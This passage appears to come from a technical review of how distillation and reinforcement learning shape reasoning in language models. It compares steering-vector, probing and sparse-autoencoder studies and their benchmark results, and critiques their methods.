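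This happened in 55% to 78% of the altered GSM8K problems for three R1-Distill models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models corrected the error within the trace less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected it within the trace in 42.7% of cases and only in the final answer in another 20.1%. Qwen3-4B also learned from a teacher, but partly by training on its own responses. That may have given it more practice at recovering from mistakes in its own text, although the models differ in other ways too.

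Phan and colleagues considered whether the models remembered the answers or solved the problem again after the trace. The effect persisted on new, unpublished problems and when the researchers hid the question while the model wrote its final answer. Hiding the question does not fully rule out that the model solved the problem again, because the trace can still contain the problem's numbers.

To find an internal signal, Phan and colleagues averaged activations during final answers that were correct despite a corrupted trace, then subtracted the average during final answers after correct traces. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the resulting "critique vector" favours "Wait", "but" and "however". Adding it to the model's activations improved the detection of errors in other written solutions by about 5 points on one benchmark, and subtracting it made detection worse. The vector may partly reflect the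 corrupted text itself, since only the corrupted traces contain an inserted error. But activations also differed between corrupted traces that led to right answers and those that led to wrong ones, so the inserted error is less likely to explain the whole signal.

Recovery was much less common when the models made their own mistakes. On unaltered GSM8K problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its traces and then gave a correct answer in about one ninth of those cases. A slip like 3 + 4 = 6 is probably easier to detect than an error the model makes because it cannot solve the problem.

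Appending "Wait", a common way to lengthen reasoning, helped all the models recover from inserted errors. An R1-Distill model can therefore have the information it needs to correct a mistake without writing the word that would start the correction. Phan and colleagues did not test the corresponding base models, so it is unclear whether that information comes from pretraining or distillation.

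## How much of the distilled model can be rebuilt by steering its base model

If distillation mainly teaches a model to use abilities it already has, it should be possible to get much of the same reasoning from the base model by intervening as it writes, without changing its weights. Researchers have tried inserting a single word, amplifying a few activations, and steering the base model wherever a reasoning model would have written something else.

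### Appending "Wait"

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) edited only the text the model generated. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they appended "Wait", sometimes several times in a row, to make it continue. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57% (15 to 17 problems), then levelled off as the model fell into loops. However, the model had already been trained on long reasoning. It was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with traces from a Google reasoning model.

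*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tests the same intervention on models with and without such training. The table shows percentage accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over three runs.

| Model | No "Wait" | One "Wait" | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8 | 77.8 | 77.8 |

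For the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the gain was two more correct responses out of 90. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 traces and reached 50% before adding any "Wait", so the traces contributed far more than the word. In Wu's runs, the first "Wait" left the answer unchanged in 86% of the Instruct model's responses and 99% of the distilled model's. When it did change an answer, the new one was sometimes wrong. With repeated use, Muennighoff and colleagues' model switched back and forth between answers to the same problem.

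### Amplifying activations in the last layers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, combined the word with a change to the activations. They collected 160 pairs of responses, each pair containing a long, correct response with self-checks and a short, wrong response with none to the same mathematics problem. They ran both through a model and looked for the values inside the MLPs that differed most between them. More than half of the largest differences were in the last layer.

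During generation, Zhao and colleagues inserted "wait" after any sentence with at least five digits, then paused this rule for four sentences. After each "wait", they amplified 150 of the selected activations. An activation A at distance t from the word became

A′ = A · (1 + α(a − b log(t + c)))

For Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted values are a = 0.17, b = 0.033 and c = −0.997. With natural logarithms and a strength α of 4, these values multiply the activation by about 2.4 at the first token after "wait", 1.4 at the tenth and 1.2 at the fiftieth. The table shows MATH500 accuracy in per cent, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

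| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 (328) | 68.0 (382) |
| "wait" only | 66.0 (377) | 64.0 (424) |
| Constant amplification only | 69.2 (329) | 64.2 (381) |
| "wait" and constant amplification | 66.4 (385) | 62.6 (417) |
| "wait" and fading amplification | 72.0 (369) | 76.0 (441) |

Inserting "wait" alone lowered accuracy in both models. Adding the fading amplification raised accuracy by 2.8 and 8 points over no intervention, but the responses stayed short. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 examples, its responses averaged 3,643 tokens on the same benchmark. The share of Qwen2.5-7B responses with signs of self-checking rose from 10% to 49%, but part of that increase comes from the inserted "wait" itself, which counts as such a sign.

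Zhao and colleagues also tracked the most responsive activation in Qwen2.5-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In both models, it rose at mostly the same positions, such as at the word "wait", and to similar values. This fits the finding that a backtracking direction already exists in a base model, although the evidence comes from one activation and a few problems.

### A vector for each kind of reasoning step

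Venhoff and colleagues used a larger set of directions and had a reasoning model select among them. Each direction corresponds to a category of reasoning step that their small sparse autoencoders had found. A language model named the categories from example sentences. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the 15 categories include performing calculation steps, listing given data and stepwise analysis. A person who labelled the same categories without seeing these names agreed fully or partly with the language model on 14 of them. Where the labels differed, the person tended to name a subject, such as calculating physical properties, while the language model tended to name a kind of step, such as applying known formulas. Some categories may therefore partly reflect the topic of a sentence.

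To train the vectors, the researchers had the reasoning model answer 9,794 questions, about half of them from competition mathematics, and the base model read each answer token by token. Wherever the base model's likeliest next token differed from the one in the answer, the researchers recorded a disagreement. The autoencoder assigned it a category c, using the reasoning model's activation at that point. The base model's activation h then became

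h′ = h + α(h, c) · V_c

where V_c is the vector for that category and α is a strength that a small network computes from h. Training adjusted only the vectors and this small network, to make the reasoning model's token more likely.

### The hybrid model

In the test, the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the hybrid adds the vector for the current category to the base model's activation, and the base model writes the token. The reasoning model determines when to add a vector and which category to use, while the base model does the computation that turns a vector such as "calculate" into an actual calculation.

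One MATH500 problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-32B gave a wrong answer by itself. With steering from Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B at about 12% of tokens, Qwen2.5-32B first estimated 1, wrote that this seemed too low, and tried specific values. It found the correct answer, 17, with a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1.

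To compare models with different starting points, Venhoff and colleagues computed

gap recovered = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5%, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B scored 93.4%, and the hybrid of the two scored 90.7%. The hybrid recovered 19.2 of the 21.9 points between the base model and the reasoning model, or 88%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the base model scored 77.3%, the reasoning model 97.2%, and the hybrid 81.7%, so the hybrid recovered only 4.4 of 19.9 points, or 22%.

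### Nine pairs of models

The same contrast held across more models, with hybrids recovering on average about 76% of the gap for the four RL-trained models and about 11% for the four distilled ones. These averages exclude QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Recovery also tended to rise with model size, but size does not explain the contrast because the distilled models were larger on average, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters compared with 0.5 to 32 billion for the RL-trained models.

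The table shows the average share of tokens, in per cent, at which each hybrid received steering.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | distillation | 15.8 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distillation | 17.6 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | distillation | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 23.3 | 23.4 |
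| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | RL | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | RL | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 11.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | both | 28.6 | 22.7 |

The distilled models disagreed with their base models about twice as often as the RL-trained ones did. The cleanest comparison is on Qwen2.5-32B, the only base model that appears with more than one kind of training. Its distilled version also disagreed with it about twice as often as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B did.

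The full reasoning model runs alongside the base model and marks each place where the base model is about to write something the reasoning model would not, so high recovery does not mean that the base model could reason this well alone. Venhoff and colleagues argued in an earlier version of the paper that 15 vectors carry too little information to dictate answers token by token. But with steering at 12% of tokens and 15 equally likely vectors, the choices of when to steer and which vector to use can carry up to about one bit per token, or 300 bits over a 300-token solution. Some of the hybrid's gain could come from pushing the base model away from mistakes at the right moment, regardless of the vector's category.

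### The 2025 version

The earlier version, a 2025 preprint, tested a different set of model pairs and reached a different conclusion. It covered the four distilled models and QwQ-32B but none of the Open-Reasoner-Zero models. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning model, with the gap recovered in brackets.

| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
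| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.8 / 80.8 / 80.8 (0%) | 66.2 / 68.4 / 78.6 (18%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.8 / 63.4 / 83.4 (56%) | 27.8 / 29.6 / 79.8 (4%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.8 / 93.0 / 94.2 (65%) | 58.6 / 75.4 / 86.4 (60%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.6 / 94.4 / 94.8 (82%) | 59.4 / 74.6 / 86.0 (57%) |
| QwQ-32B | 92.6 / 94.8 / 96.4 (58%) | 63.4 / 84.4 / 86.4 (91%) |

From these results, Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, and suggested that distillation may do the same. But none of the five models was trained with reinforcement learning alone. The preprint treated QwQ-32B as the RL-trained example, but the 2026 version classes it as mixed. The later evidence, which adds four purely RL-trained models, supports the claim about reinforcement learning much better than the one about distillation.

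The percentages also make small changes look large. The 82% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GSM8K represents 1.8 points of a 2.2-point gap. For the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, the reasoning model scored lower than its base, so there was no gap to recover. Qwen2.5-32B is listed with two base scores on MATH500, 59.4% and 63.4%, which gives an idea of how much the measurements can vary.

Prompting explains much of the difference between the two versions' base scores. In 2025, the researchers gave the base and hybrid models a chain-of-thought prompt. In 2026, they used a bare question-and-answer prompt, so that any reasoning would have to come from the steering. Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.8% on GSM8K with the 2025 prompt and 77.3% with the 2026 prompt. Its 2026 hybrid scored 81.7%, well below what the base model had scored with the chain-of-thought prompt alone. Other test conditions may also have changed,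 but a step-by-step prompt could probably close some of the gap that the 2026 hybrids recover.

The earlier hybrid had two further advantages. It used a general "bias vector", trained on randomly chosen reasoning traces, in addition to the category vectors. It also tried several steering strengths at each point and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability, so the reasoning model had some influence on the wording. The 2026 version replaces that search with the small strength network.

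Venhoff and colleagues tested the parts of the earlier hybrid on MATH500 with QwQ-32B, the pair with the highest recovery. The last column gives each version's share of the full 21-point gain.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4 | – |
| Bias vector only | 76.8 | 64% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2 | 66% |
| Bias vector and category vectors, category chosen at random | 77.8 | 69% |
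| Full hybrid | 84.4 | 100% |

The bias vector alone supplied nearly two thirds of the gain. According to Venhoff and colleagues, it mainly captures style and structure, such as more self-contained explanations. Choosing the right category at the right time added 6.6 points over a random choice, or 33 problems out of 500. This is evidence that timing matters, but it comes from one model pair on one benchmark, and the constant bias vector contributed more.

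### Whether distillation adds new mechanisms

The low recovery for distilled models suggests that distillation adds mechanisms the base model lacks, whereas reinforcement learning mostly uses existing ones. Venhoff and colleagues concede that their steering vectors may instead fail to capture what distillation changed. Several features of the experiment also made the distilled models harder to imitate.

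A hybrid that disagrees with its base model twice as often needs twice as many successful steering interventions. Suppose a solution has 300 tokens and each intervention works 97% of the time. If 8.6% of tokens are steered, the RL average on GSM8K, all 26 interventions succeed in about 45% of solutions. If 17.9% are steered, the average for distillation, all 54 succeed in about 19%. The real effect should be smaller, because a failed intervention doesn't always ruin the answer. Frequent disagreement also didn't prevent recovery for QwQ-32B, at least with the extra help of the 2025 method.

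Much of the disagreement may be about style. A distilled model has learned to write like its teacher. *ReJump* (2025), which maps how models move between solution attempts, found that distilled models in most cases resemble the teacher more than the base model. RL-trained models learn from their own responses, so their text can stay closer to what the base model would write. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) formalizes this difference in a simplified model, where reinforcement learning strengthens all the valid strategies a model already has, while fine-tuning leaves only the strategies in the demonstrations.

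Differences in style alone should not lower the hybrid's accuracy, because a model can reach the right answer in its own words. But the vectors were trained on every kind of disagreement, including those that didn't matter to the solution. If most examples in a category differ only in wording, its vector will mostly encode wording and may have little effect where the reasoning differs. The base model also writes most of the hybrid's tokens without steering, so a distilled model has to judge text unlike the traces it was trained on.

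The categories worked badly for at least one distilled model. In the hybrid with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, restating the problem accounted for 82% of the steering on MATH500 and "metacognitive markers" for another 17%. Four fifths of the disagreements over competition mathematics can't plausibly concern restating the problem, so this category probably combined many different steps. In the Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B hybrid, the three most common categories together accounted for 69%. But poor categories cannot be the whole explanation, because the 14-billion-parameter pair's 22% on GSM8K was twice the average for distilled models.

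Short responses may also have limited the steering vectors. Venhoff and colleagues cut off the reasoning model's training responses at 2,048 tokens, less than half the average length of DeepSeek's distillation samples. The vectors probably captured little from the later parts of long traces, where a model compares approaches or checks a finished solution.

Independent evidence suggests that fine-tuning can change a model's internal computation more than reinforcement learning does. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found little difference between the two after mild training on a new task. After stronger training, fine-tuning reorganised the base model's circuits more, leaving a circuit of about 265 attention heads, compared with about 295 after reinforcement learning. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning produced more lasting new heads. Yet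 the RL-trained model's output probabilities had moved further from the base model's. A high rate of next-token disagreement is therefore not a reliable measure of internal change.

Fine-tuning could also reorganise a model's circuits without adding an ability. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such training teaches new reasoning or mainly the surface form of the traces.

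### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

The evidence that the base model already has these abilities is stronger when researchers train the vectors on correct answers instead of another model's tokens. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the original weights and added one trainable vector to the residual stream at the end of every layer. They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding a correct final answer in a box. Unlike the hybrid, the steered model needs no reasoning model during use, and its vectors are the same for every question and token.

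The table compares the vectors with reinforcement learning on all weights. Each model was trained and tested on the same data set, and scores are accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Data set | Before training | All weights | Vectors only | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 92% |
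| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 92% |

Some of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1% on GSM8K here but 37.8% in the 2025 hybrid experiments, probably because a base model rarely puts its answer in the required box. Starting from 37.8%, the vectors would still recover about 84% of the gap. The Instruct model began at 66.0%, so the required format can explain less of its gain. With that model, the vectors matched full training.

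In the later *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks. Full reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 14.3% to 43.8%. One vector per layer raised it to 42.9%, and a single vector at the best layer raised it to 40.1%. Before training, the model scored 24.8% when it always chose the most likely token instead of sampling, so about a third of the gain from full training could come from choosing likely tokens more often.

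An early vector's effect at later layers was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there, so the two did not simply repeat each other, although both improved accuracy by similar amounts. Vectors also transferred between related models. Those from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the Instruct version 74% of the gain from its own vectors, while transfer from Instruct to base gave 28%. Transfer sometimes failed completely, as when vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

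Sinii and colleagues interpret such results by assuming that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. The experiments do not prove this, because the vector could make existing components work together in a new way. But a fixed vector contains no information about a particular problem, so the frozen network must do the calculation. For these benchmarks, the base models already had most of what reinforcement learning later used.

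The comparison with distillation is uneven because distillation often improves scores more than reinforcement learning does. In the later study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 and 13.3% on AIME 2025 after full reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started from the same model, scored 40.0% and 43.3% when Park and colleagues tested it. Test conditions differed, including a limit of about 4,000 tokens in the reinforcement-learning experiment, but the gap on AIME 2025 is large. Steering vectors that match a smaller improvement might not match a larger one, whichever method produced it.

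A fairer test would compare training one vector per layer with training all the weights, using the same teacher traces for both. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) offers a loose parallel in image generators, where vectors recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning. Low-rank adapters, which make small trainable changes to the weight matrices, did detectably better than vectors of the same total size after supervised fine-tuning, but not after reinforcement learning.

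For language models, Zhao and colleagues come closest. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 817 long reasoning examples by training only low-rank adapters and a small module that amplifies 100 activations in the last layer. The resulting model scored 90.2% on MATH500 and 70.0% on GPQA, compared with 91.6% and 69.2% after full fine-tuning. So the model could learn to imitate long reasoning with most of its weights unchanged. But the trained part, 1.51% of the model's parameters, is still nearly half a billion numbers, whereas one vector per layer would have only a few hundred thousand.

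## Where prompted and distilled reasoning lie in activation space

In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, each token corresponds to a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and a written solution is a path through that space. If distillation makes a model compute in a new way, its paths might pass through regions that prompted reasoning does not reach. But activations also carry information about words, formatting and position, so two paths can diverge simply because the texts differ.

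### Long and ordinary chains of thought in one model

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, kept each model fixed and varied the text. They took 100 examples from each of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with both long and ordinary chains of thought from a data set distilled from an early preview of R1. They fed these to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the activation at the last token.

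Tang and colleagues plotted the activations using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a flat plane and keeps neighbouring points together where possible. The long chains formed one cluster and the ordinary chains another, most clearly in the middle layers. The shift from ordinary to long looked similar in all four subjects. Mathematics formed compact clusters, while the other subjects were more scattered. They conclude that the models encode long reasoning as a general ability, and that each subject adds its own component.

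The maps are weak evidence for an ability. The long mathematics chains averaged 2,628 tokens and the ordinary ones 401, so activations that reflected only position in the text, or a conversational tone, could also form two clusters. The models also processed these chains as input rather than generating them. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, 2025) finds separate regions for wordy chains and for concise ones made up mostly of formulas, again within a single model, so style and length may be enough to create such regions.

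### Steering towards the long region

Tang and colleagues also tested whether moving activations towards the long region improves answers. From the mathematics examples, they computed

p = mean over problems of (activation after the long chain − activation after the ordinary chain)

They added 0.1p to the first token's activation at a middle layer, then rescaled the result to the activation's original length. For the subject component, they found the eight stored problems most similar to the new one and averaged the activations from their ordinary chains. They then added this average to the last token's activation, also at a strength of 0.1.

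The table compares the full method with a step-by-step prompt, a vector built from prompts that ask for steps and prompts that don't, and fine-tuning on 100 long chains from each subject. Scores are accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Method | MATH-OAI | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | step-by-step prompt | 72.8 | 13.3 | 47.5 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | prompt vector | 73.8 | 16.7 | 52.5 | 33.3 |
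| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | fine-tuning | 74.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | full method | 76.2 | 26.7 | 60.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | step-by-step prompt | 48.2 | 3.3 | 30.0 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | prompt vector | 49.4 | 10.0 | 32.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | fine-tuning | 50.2 | 13.3 | 35.0 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | full method | 51.6 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 30.3 |

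The full method made Qwen's responses longer, and each model solved four more AIME problems with it than with the step-by-step prompt. The Llama model's 20.2% on GPQA is below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its gain there may come from giving more answers in a usable form.

The direction between the two regions had little effect by itself. Without the subject component, Qwen scored 74.2% on MATH-OAI and 32.3% on GPQA, about the same as with the prompt vector. The Llama model scored 50.6% and 26.8%, about one point higher than with the prompt vector. If the direction gave access to a separate ability for long reasoning, it should have clearly outperformed the prompt vector, which only prompts the model to work in steps.

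### Step numbers in three sibling models

Sun and colleagues looked for structure that prompted and distilled models share. They had Llama-3.1-8B, its Instruct version and R1-Distill-Llama-8B solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps, and recorded the activation just before each "Step" and before the marker that introduces the final answer. For each step number, they trained a linear probe to detect whether the model was about to begin that step.

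They then applied the probes from one model to the activations of another. At the best layer, accuracy was above 0.90 for nearly all combinations. The table gives the average over all layers.

| Probe from | Tested on | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Answer marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruct | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Base | R1-Distill | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
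| Instruct | Base | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| R1-Distill | Base | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Instruct | R1-Distill | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| R1-Distill | Instruct | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Only 17 of these 36 averages are above 0.90, although Sun and colleagues describe them as mostly above it. Twelve of those 17 are for Steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is an easy case because it probably comes right after the prompt, while every other step follows text the model has written.

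The yes-or-no format also inflates the later figures. If every solution had five steps and an answer marker, a probe that always output "no" would be right 83% of the time. Sun and colleagues weighted the classes equally in training, which makes such a probe less likely, but a shift between two models' activations could still bias a transferred probe towards "no". The best-layer results are still good evidence of shared structure, but the averages for Steps 3 to 5 are much weaker evidence.

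The two trained models may have moved away from the base in different directions. Over Steps 3 to 5 and the answer marker, probes averaged 0.82 to 0.84 between Instruct and R1-Distill, compared with 0.87 to 0.89 between either of them and the base.

### The end of reasoning

The models differed most clearly just before the answer marker. A probe at layer 0 identified this point with accuracy above 0.99 in R1-Distill, 0.93 in the base model and 0.80 in Instruct. Sun and colleagues conclude that distillation makes activations reach a region associated with the end of reasoning at an earlier layer, without organising them in a new way.

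A simpler explanation is that R1-Distill may write a characteristic token before the marker that it rarely writes before a step. The states they stored begin with the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model has processed its context. If this is their layer 0, the activation there identifies only the current token. Comparing the tokens that precede the marker in each model would test this explanation.

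The required "Step" format also kept R1-Distill from writing its usual long traces. Its solutions had a median of five steps, compared with six for the base model and four for Instruct. The three models therefore share structure when they write similar text, but R1-Distill's usual traces may have a different structure.

Sun and colleagues also tested Instruct with other formats. When the model could write freely, probes trained on the numbered solutions still reached 0.83 to 0.93 at their best layers, even though the activations were only moderately similar. They report no such test for R1-Distill.

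### Following and steering the path

In the Instruct model, correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions followed similar paths at first and separated near the end. A classifier based on the last part of the path scored 0.87 at predicting whether the answer would be correct, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers based on the first steps scored about 0.63.

Sun and colleagues used this difference to correct solutions as the model wrote them. They averaged the activations of correct solutions before each step to get an ideal path. Whenever a new solution strayed too far from this path, they pushed its activation back toward it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems that took six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on problems that took seven. It barely changed on problems that took fewer steps.

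They could also change the length of a solution. For each layer, they computed

s = mean over steps of (activation before the answer marker − activation before the step)

Adding s just before the answer marker shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it made the model keep reasoning. At strengths of up to 0.4, accuracy changed by about one percentage point. Above 0.8, the model often got stuck repeating itself, so the extra text was no longer useful.

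The correctness signal depended more on format than the progress signal did. The step probes transferred fairly well to free-form GSM8K solutions, but the correctness classifier's score fell from 0.87 to 0.60. These experiments all used Instruct, so they did not test whether a distilled model's long traces have an ideal path of this kind.

### The starting state and the written text

Other researchers let each model generate its own text and compare the shapes of the paths its activations take. *Topology of Reasoning* (2025) turns activations into graphs and finds more cycles in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B than in Qwen2.5-32B, at every layer and task tested. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model move back and forth between nearby regions on GSM8K, while those of its reasoning version pass through separate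 clusters in stages. But a trace that returns to an earlier idea could produce a cycle in any model that processes it.

In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the effect of the text from that of the weights. They studied seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, including base, Instruct, R1-Distill and RL-trained versions. They trained a probe to predict the correct answer from the last layer's activation, before the model wrote anything and at intervals during its solution. The tasks were logic puzzles, chains of deductions, mathematics problems and factual questions, all with a fixed set of possible answers.

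Later training made little difference to the accuracy of probes applied before the first written token. In 13 of 16 versions of the tasks, the best model's probe was less than 5 points more accurate than the base model's. Written answers improved far more. On medium-difficulty multiple-choice logic puzzles, the largest gain was 1.6 points for the probe and 33.2 points for the written answer.

That contrast probably exaggerates how much reasoning during generation improved. On two-option mathematics questions, the largest gain in written accuracy was 54.3 points, so the base model must have scored below 46%, which is worse than guessing. Some of the gain must come from giving a usable answer.

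As the models generated text, the probe's accuracy rose on hard reasoning tasks and stayed fairly stable on factual questions. Its final accuracy was higher for strong reasoning models. On easy deductions, the probe was almost perfect at the start, and its accuracy tended to fall, especially for the strong reasoning models. Long reasoning can therefore move a model away from a state that already contains the answer.

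Zhang and colleagues then gave the Instruct model chains of thought written by the base model, by R1-Distill and by Instruct itself. The probe's accuracy depended more on which model had written the text than on which model was reading it. Instruct's activations also moved closer to R1-Distill's on a t-SNE map when it read R1-Distill's text. Text of the same length as Instruct's own chains, either rows of dots or a solution to an unrelated problem, did not improve the probe's accuracy, so extra tokens alone cannot explain the effect.

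One weakness of this result is that a chain of thought often states the answer before it ends, so the probe may simply be detecting the answer in the text. The experiment still helps explain Tang and colleagues' clusters. An Instruct model's activations can enter a "long reasoning" region when it processes a long trace, even if the model would rarely generate one.

Activations also depend on the model's weights. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, distilled students and their base model had quite different late-layer activations on the same text. *PRISM* (2026) compares models before and after mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, after which the model writes long chains of thought. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between last-layer activations before and after this stage was about 0.63 on mathematics questions and 0.89 on Wikipedia text. Reinforcement learning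 afterwards changed the activations much less. Two models can therefore encode the same answer at a similar point in the text while their activations differ in other respects.

### One distilled model with thinking on and off

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed by running the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in two modes. It solved mathematics problems normally and with an empty thinking block, which makes it write a solution immediately. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 13 for each mode, then examined the 20 features with the largest total activation.

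With thinking on, these features had a mean activation of about 9.0 and a maximum of about 75. With thinking off, the mean was about 11.7 and the maximum about 60. Cheng, Lu and colleagues describe the activations as sparse and intense with thinking on, and more diffuse with it off.

Two features account for most of the first pattern. The strongest, feature 4416, had values of 73 to 75 at every level of difficulty, and the second strongest had a value of about 53. If the mean of 9.0 covers all 20 features, these two make up about 70% of the total of 180. Feature 4416 was most active on trial calculations and phrases such as "Wait, let's see". With thinking off, the strongest feature was most active on mathematical notation.

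The two modes also produce different kinds of text. A thinking trace is conversational, while a final solution contains more formulas, so the autoencoders may have learned the style of each text. It would be fairer to compare the solution that follows a thinking trace with the one written after an empty block, because both are final solutions. The autoencoders were also trained separately, with different amounts of data and different settings, which could affect the size of their activations. Their features do not correspond to each other.

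To test what the features do, Cheng, Lu and colleagues suppressed three of them, one at a time, inside the thinking block:

| Feature suppressed | Words such as "wait" or "maybe" per 1,000 tokens | Output length | Responses that kept a boxed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +34.2 | +454% | 0% |
| 4416 | −19.4 | +410% | 10% |
| 8893 | −4.3 | +107% | 0% |

In all three cases, the text became longer and more repetitive and contained less mathematical notation. Cheng, Lu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of fragile coordination between specialised reasoning features. But removing any feature this active could damage the model in general, and the experiment did not include a control that removed equally active features unrelated to reasoning.

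### Thinking on and off in Qwen3

Qwen3 has a cleaner switch between thinking and non-thinking modes because its training included answering directly after the empty thinking block, as Adhinarta and colleagues note. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows that the user's part of the prompt is the same in both modes. Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations for the question are identical, and any difference must begin at the block.

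Turning thinking off in a hybrid model does not remove all long reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 4,062 with it off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) finds that hybrid models in direct mode write longer responses than an ordinary instruction-tuned model and still use words of reflection. Comparing the two modes is therefore closer to comparing more reasoning with less than to comparing distilled reasoning with prompted reasoning.

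Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how far activations move as Qwen3-4B writes. For the activation h at token t and layer l, they computed

movement(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖

and averaged this over tokens and layers. They gave more weight to layers that changed the activation most, with weights proportional to

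exp(‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖)

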